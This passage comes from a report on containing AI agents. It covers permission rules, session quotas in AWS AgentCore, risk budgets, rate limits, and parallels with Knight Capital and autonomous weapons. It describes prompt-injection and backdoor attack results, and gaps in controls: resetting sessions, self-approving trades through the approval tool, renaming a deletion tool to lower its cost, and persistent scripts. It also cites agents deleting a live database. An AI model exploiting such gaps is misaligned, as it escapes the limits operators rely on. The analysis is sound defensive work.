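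The difference from limits on number is clearest when agents delegate. If none of the 111 agents in the earlier example can obtain the database password, the $2 million loss is impossible, and the same would be true of a million agents, without counting anything. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator and six specialist agents under one shared set of rules, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it.

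Rules that depend on what the user wanted are harder to pass down to subagents. A subagent receives its parent's instruction as if it were the user's request, so everything in it seems authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent hands over a task, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, to review its actions, but by then it can only add a warning.

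A limit on the type of action can stop an agent from creating persistent state. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block new scheduled jobs and new login keys, which are two of the ways an agent's effects can outlast its run. These rules would not have stopped Ash's endless scripts if Ash was allowed to start background processes.

An auditor can confirm a 25-step limit by reading one line of configuration, but that line doesn't show whether the agent can delete a database. A list of permissions does, provided the auditor also knows every credential the agent can reach and every tool that could delete the database another way. Progent's solver can prove that one set of rules is no looser than another, but it can't determine whether either set suits the agent's task.

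### What governance documents recommend

Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The country's digital ministry described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published a revised version in May after more than 60 companies commented.

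IMDA mainly recommends limits on the type of action. It advises organisations to give agents only the tools and data a task needs, to withhold write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it, and to require approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletions and payments. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action. IMDA also includes rate limits, which restrict the number of actions, among the controls that apply while an agent runs.

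IMDA also asks organisations to audit the people who approve agents' actions. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take, because very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they aren't reading the requests. The 3% rejection rate in Claude Code would be a warning sign by this measure, but it could also mean that the agent seldom proposes anything harmful. Occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, as in Anthropic's test, would show whether people are reading the requests.

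The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published a list of common security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, and leaked credentials that let an agent operate beyond its intended scope (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle behind it as "least agency", or giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Runaway use of resources, the problem that step limits handle best, appears in OWASP's list for language-model applications as "unbounded consumption" (Dehghantanha and Homayoun).

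OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) already proposed both approaches. It suggested that people approve high-stakes actions, such as large irreversible payments, and that agents be unable to take some actions at all, such as controlling weapons. It also suggested periodic time-outs, after which a person would have to review and reauthorise the agent, to prevent accidents when agents run for a long time without supervision.

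OpenAI had already worried that approval might turn into a "rubber stamp", and asked whether a minimum review time would help. Anthropic's test confirms the worry for routine coding work, but it doesn't show whether a minimum review time would help, because Anthropic reported no figures on how long the testers looked at each request. OpenAI also expected fixed restrictions to become less effective as agents grew more capable, particularly for agents that had not learned in training to respect them.

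## Can one rule limit number, type and size together?

A quota sets a maximum number or total value for one kind of action. An operator might allow a shop's support agent 20 writes to the live database, $500 of refunds and no volume deletions per run. If a write can change only one record, and a wrong record costs $50 to repair, the agent can do at most 20 × $50 + $500 = $1,500 of harm in a run, however many steps it takes.

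The bound *N* × *h* multiplies the number of actions an agent may take by the harm of the worst one, which gave $100 million for the refund agent with the database password. If each kind of action has its own quota, the bound is the sum of each quota times the worst harm that kind of action can do, so an agent can be allowed many harmless actions and only a few dangerous ones.

A quota on total value limits many small payments as well as large ones, but a quota on the number of actions still needs a limit on the size of each. One write command can change every row in a table, so 20 writes to a table of 10,000 customers could make 200,000 row changes.

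### Rules that look at the whole session

Enforcing a quota requires a record of what the agent has already done. In August 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added support for such quotas to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, the decision on a request depends on earlier actions in the same session. A gateway records the agent's tool calls, and the software checks each new call against that record before the call runs. Operators write the rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that can count past actions and add up their values.

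AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has one rule that forbids more than three transfers within five minutes, and another that forbids a transfer if it would bring the last five minutes' total to 3,000 or more. If the amounts are in dollars and an agent tries three $1,000 transfers in that time, the second rule blocks the third transfer. Both rules count the transfer under review, so the agent can't exceed the limits as it can when software adds up costs afterwards.

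Each rule is weak without the other. A limit on number alone would allow three transfers of $90,000 in five minutes. The cap on value applies to a rolling window, so an agent that stays just below it can transfer nearly $36,000 an hour, or about $860,000 a day. A longer window would help, but AWS allows at most 24 hours. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS also plans windows tied to fixed clock times, which would suit a budget per calendar day.

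AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) applies the method to an imaginary private bank whose agent trades for clients. The agent may trade at most $60,000 per session, and an adviser must separately approve each trade over $25,000. After trades of $15,000 and $22,000, a $30,000 trade would bring the total to $67,000, so the software should refuse it even if the adviser approves.

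The code printed with this example would not reliably do that. The cap rule adds up amounts attached to price lookups, not trades. It is also a permission, and Dogwood allows any action that has one permission unless a prohibition overrides it. A trade that broke the cap could therefore still pass under the bank's separate rule about recent prices. The approval rule checks for the word "approved" in what the caller sent to the approval tool, so an agent with access to that tool could approve its own trades. The two caps on transfers described above are prohibitions, so no permission can override them, but another example in the same documentation writes its cap as a permission. Rules that combine several limits are harder to get right than a step limit, and an error may go unnoticed until somebody tests an action the rule should block.

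The limits also apply only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends open sessions, so an agent that had traded $50,000 when an administrator changed a policy could then trade up to another $60,000.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that prevents such resets for tokens. It gives each part of a task a single token budget, which neither a retry nor a new plan renews. If something interrupts the work, the agent can draw only on a recovery pool that all the parts share and nobody refills. The same design could work for payments, but Chen and colleagues limit tokens, and their guarantee excludes external side effects that the software can't observe.

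There is little evidence on how well combined limits work in practice. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) review agents that help run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They propose a contract for each level of autonomy that lists the permitted tools, the evidence an agent must collect, the checks it can't bypass, its budget, and how to reverse its changes. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems, which need the contract most.

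### One budget for all kinds of action

Quotas keep a separate count for each kind of action. A risk budget instead gives each run a single total, such as 100 units. Every action uses up some of those units, and the system blocks any action that needs more than the run has left.

| Action | Price in units | How many fit in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 0 | No limit |
| Edit a record | 1 | 100 |
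| Delete a volume | 1,000 | None |

The single budget allows unlimited reading, up to 100 edits and no deletions. Even an agent that has made no edits can't delete anything, because one deletion would require ten times the whole budget.

If no action can do more than *v* dollars of harm per unit it uses, and harms add up, a run limited to *B* units can do at most *v* × *B* dollars of harm. For example, at $10 per unit, a run limited to 100 units can do at most $1,000 of harm. A step limit is the special case in which every action uses one unit, so *v* must be at least as large as the most harm any single action can do.

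If someone mistakenly assigns the deletion 1 unit, the agent can delete the live database in its first step and have 99 units left. The bound rises to 100 × $2 million = $200 million, though the real loss is $2 million if there is only one database. A budget of 50 units, or even 1, would still allow the deletion. Assigning the deletion 100 units would also allow it, as long as the agent had not edited anything first.

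Counting reading as zero can also be wrong, because when an agent leaks private records, only the message it sends counts toward the limit. To prevent this, sending would have to count for more after the agent has read something private.

### Pricing the worst likely outcome

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a risk budget in which the price can depend on what has happened so far. The run has 20 units. Before each action, the software looks at the user's request, the results so far and the units already spent. It then estimates the action's risk in four stages:

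1. The agent proposes an action, such as a call to a particular tool.
2. The software has the model draw 200 possible outputs for that action, such as different versions of the call.
3. It prices each one, using fixed rules and a score from GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model.
4. It sorts the prices and averages the highest 11, giving slightly more weight to the highest.

The software compares this average with the units left in the budget.

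| Estimated risk | Response |
|---|---|
| Below the remaining budget | Allow the action |
| Exactly equal to it | Allow the action, then end the run |
| Above it | Reject the action and have the agent choose another; after about three failed retries, give a fixed safe reply and end the run |

Suppose the agent has 12 units left, and 190 of the 200 versions use 1 unit while ten use 15. The average of all 200 is 1.7, which is within the limit. The average of the highest 11 is about 13.7, so the software rejects the action. Pan and colleagues chose this method because an ordinary average hides rare outcomes that use many units. But 200 samples will often miss very rare ones. A version that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts would be missing from the sample 82% of the time.

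The fixed rules start from a risk level, which depends partly on words in the tool's name. They multiply its base price by factors for the type of operation, for an outside address and for private data. Applying the printed rules to four actions, before GPT-5 mini's score, gives these prices:

| Tool and target | Risk level | Price | How many fit in 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file_read`, internal file | Low | 0.4 | 50 |
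| `delete_volume`, internal system | High | 13.2 | 1 |
| `send_email`, to a colleague | Critical | At least 21.6 | None |
| `delete_volume`, outside address | Critical | 47.5 | None |

The fiftieth file read would use up the budget exactly, so the run would end there, as it would under a 50-step limit. The agent could delete one internal volume but could not email a colleague, because the list of dangerous words includes both "send" and "email" but only one word in `delete_volume`. GPT-5 mini's score may correct this, but only if the model detects the problem.

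Pan and colleagues tested the method against planted attacks, including on AgentDojo and ASB, which Shi and colleagues used for Progent.

| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With the risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, attack in the user's prompt | Average of four | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| ASB, attack in a tool's result | Average of four | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| ASB, hidden backdoor | Average of four | 85.2% | 35.2% |
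| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

On ASB, agents that weren't under attack completed about as many tasks as before, but in the first test nearly half the attacks still succeeded. For attacks in a tool's result, the paper's text gives an average improvement of about 70%, but the printed averages show a 39% reduction.

The budget seems to matter. When Pan and colleagues removed it, attacks in the user's prompt succeeded against the GPT-4o agent 73.3% of the time, compared with 40.4% under the full method. But attacks succeeded only 55.5% of the time against the same agent with no defence at all, so the versions probably differed in other ways too. Pan and colleagues' comparison with Progent is also doubtful. They report that Progent lowered the attack success rate against the GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo only from 47.5% to 46.5%, while Shi and colleagues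 report a drop from 39.9% to 1.0% for the same model and benchmark.

It is also unclear how often the budget blocks harmless actions. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 36.7%, but that equals the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent failed, and an agent with no defence scores 43.3% on the same measure. Pan and colleagues chose the budget of 20 by trying values from 5 to 10,000 on the same kind of attacks they later reported results for, so another workplace may need a different number. The method uses 2.3 times as much computation as running without a defence. The tests in the table cover planted attacks, not an agent's own mistakes, such as confusing a live database with a test copy. However, the method raised the GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.44 to 0.76 out of 1 on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, which includes unsafe behaviour without an attacker.

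### Rate limits and the time it takes to react

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take per minute or per hour. It slows losses without capping the total, and the loss from a repeated harmful action is

loss = rate × loss per action × time until someone intervenes.

If a faulty agent issues refunds of $100, lowering its rate from five a minute to one a minute cuts the loss by 80% if stopping the agent takes just as long.

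| Refunds per minute | Someone stops it after 10 minutes | Nobody looks from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | $1,890,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $378,000 |

The time it takes to stop an agent can also depend on how fast it acts. Suppose an agent issues $100 refunds, an alarm goes off when they total $10,000, and a person needs 15 more minutes to stop the agent. At five refunds a minute, the shop loses $10,000 before the alarm and $7,500 after it. At one a minute, it loses the same $10,000 more slowly, then $1,500. The rate limit reduces only the loss after the alarm, and if nobody responds, it only delays the loss. It also doesn't prevent a single large action. The PocketOS deletion would have complied with a limit of one request a day.

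AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced rate limits for AgentCore alongside Dogwood. These limits cap each user's requests, tokens and connection time per second or per minute, and AWS presents them mainly as a way to control cost. The bank example instead limits the third term of the formula. After 15 minutes without contact with the adviser, the agent can still look up prices but can no longer trade. This helps as long as the adviser checks the trades when in contact with the agent, but asking it an unrelated question also restarts the 15 minutes.

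### 212 orders at Knight Capital

Stock markets dealt with automated losses of this kind long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, ordinary trading software at the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the resulting case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

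Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router was supposed to stop sending these smaller orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 and moved the part that counted the shares in 2005, without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so the old function remained on that server. When the market opened, a setting that Knight had reused for the new software switched the old function on.

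That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders long after those 212 were filled. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The formula for losses fits these figures. The router made roughly 1,500 trades a second for 2,700 seconds, and each trade cost Knight about $115 on average. No single trade was large or of a forbidden type, and a person could not have approved them one by one. A limit on the number of customer orders would not have helped either, because 212 was an ordinary number. Like a limit on an agent's tool calls, it would have counted requests before one request turned into thousands of actions.

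Knight's staff were watching, but too slowly. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

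Knight already had a suitable position limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. If the loss had stayed in the same proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would also have worked, and the SEC names this as a missing control.

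The SEC had already adopted a rule against such failures in 2010, known as 15c3-5 or the market access rule. It requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer" and, where appropriate, to individual sectors and securities. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them.

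The rule covers orders from all of a firm's programs together. A similar rule for agents would cap the total value of payments made by all of a company's agents across all sessions, and the payment system would enforce it. This would avoid the resets that weaken AWS's session limits.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and an SEC press release (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Choosing the thresholds is still difficult, because one set too high allows large losses and one set too low blocks legitimate trades. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a review by the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms with unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and unreasonable daily limits for customers.

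### Limits on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed combining several limits on autonomous weapons, where the harm is death rather than lost money. It defines these as systems that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2021 it called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people.

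For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature (such as tanks or missile launchers). It would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, allow its use only where there are no civilians, and require that people supervise it and can switch it off in time.

The person who switches on such a weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of its attacks, but the laws of war still require that person to judge whether civilians are at risk. A commander who has just checked a valley can make that judgement for the next 30 minutes, but hardly for the next week, when buses may be using the road again. The situation is more likely to differ from the one the commander judged if the weapon covers a larger area, runs for longer or makes more attacks.

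None of these limits would be enough alone. A weapon that may attack only once can still hit a bus, and one that may attack only tanks can hit a tank parked beside a school. A 30-minute limit offers little protection if the weapon can cross a city in that time. The ICRC's list resembles the quotas above but also requires that somebody can intervene.

Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. A group of government experts is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions there need consensus, so a few states can block a treaty. States had not adopted one by early October.

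### Setting the prices in advance

Every rule in this section requires someone to decide beforehand how much weight to give each action. This is easy with payments, because the request contains the amount. For most other actions, the same request can be harmless or disastrous depending on facts it does not contain. The right weight for the `volumeDelete` request at PocketOS, for example, depended on which volume it named and on whether Railway let customers undo the deletion.

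How much an action should count toward the limit can also depend on earlier actions. If deleting a file and deleting its backup each count for a small fixed amount, whichever deletion comes second will count for too little, because it removes the last copy.

A language model can score actions as they come up, as GPT-5 mini does for Pan and colleagues, but it has the same gaps in its information. Their scorer also receives only a shortened version of each tool call's contents. The part cut from a long deletion command could be the `~/` that stands for the user's whole home directory.

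Pan and colleagues tested scoring errors by changing 10% of the scores at random, and the share of successful attacks rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples. But if a scorer always rates one kind of deletion too low, all 200 samples are wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't correct the error.

Finally, someone has to decide how much of the budget an unlisted action uses. Under Pan and colleagues' fixed rules, a tool whose name contains no listed word counts as medium risk. If "purge" isn't on the full list, renaming `delete_volume` to `purge_volume` would reduce the units it uses from 13.2 to 4.4, and the agent could delete four volumes instead of one unless GPT-5 mini's score made up the difference. Making each unlisted action use more than the whole budget would prevent this, but like a list of allowed actions, it would also block useful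 actions that nobody had foreseen.
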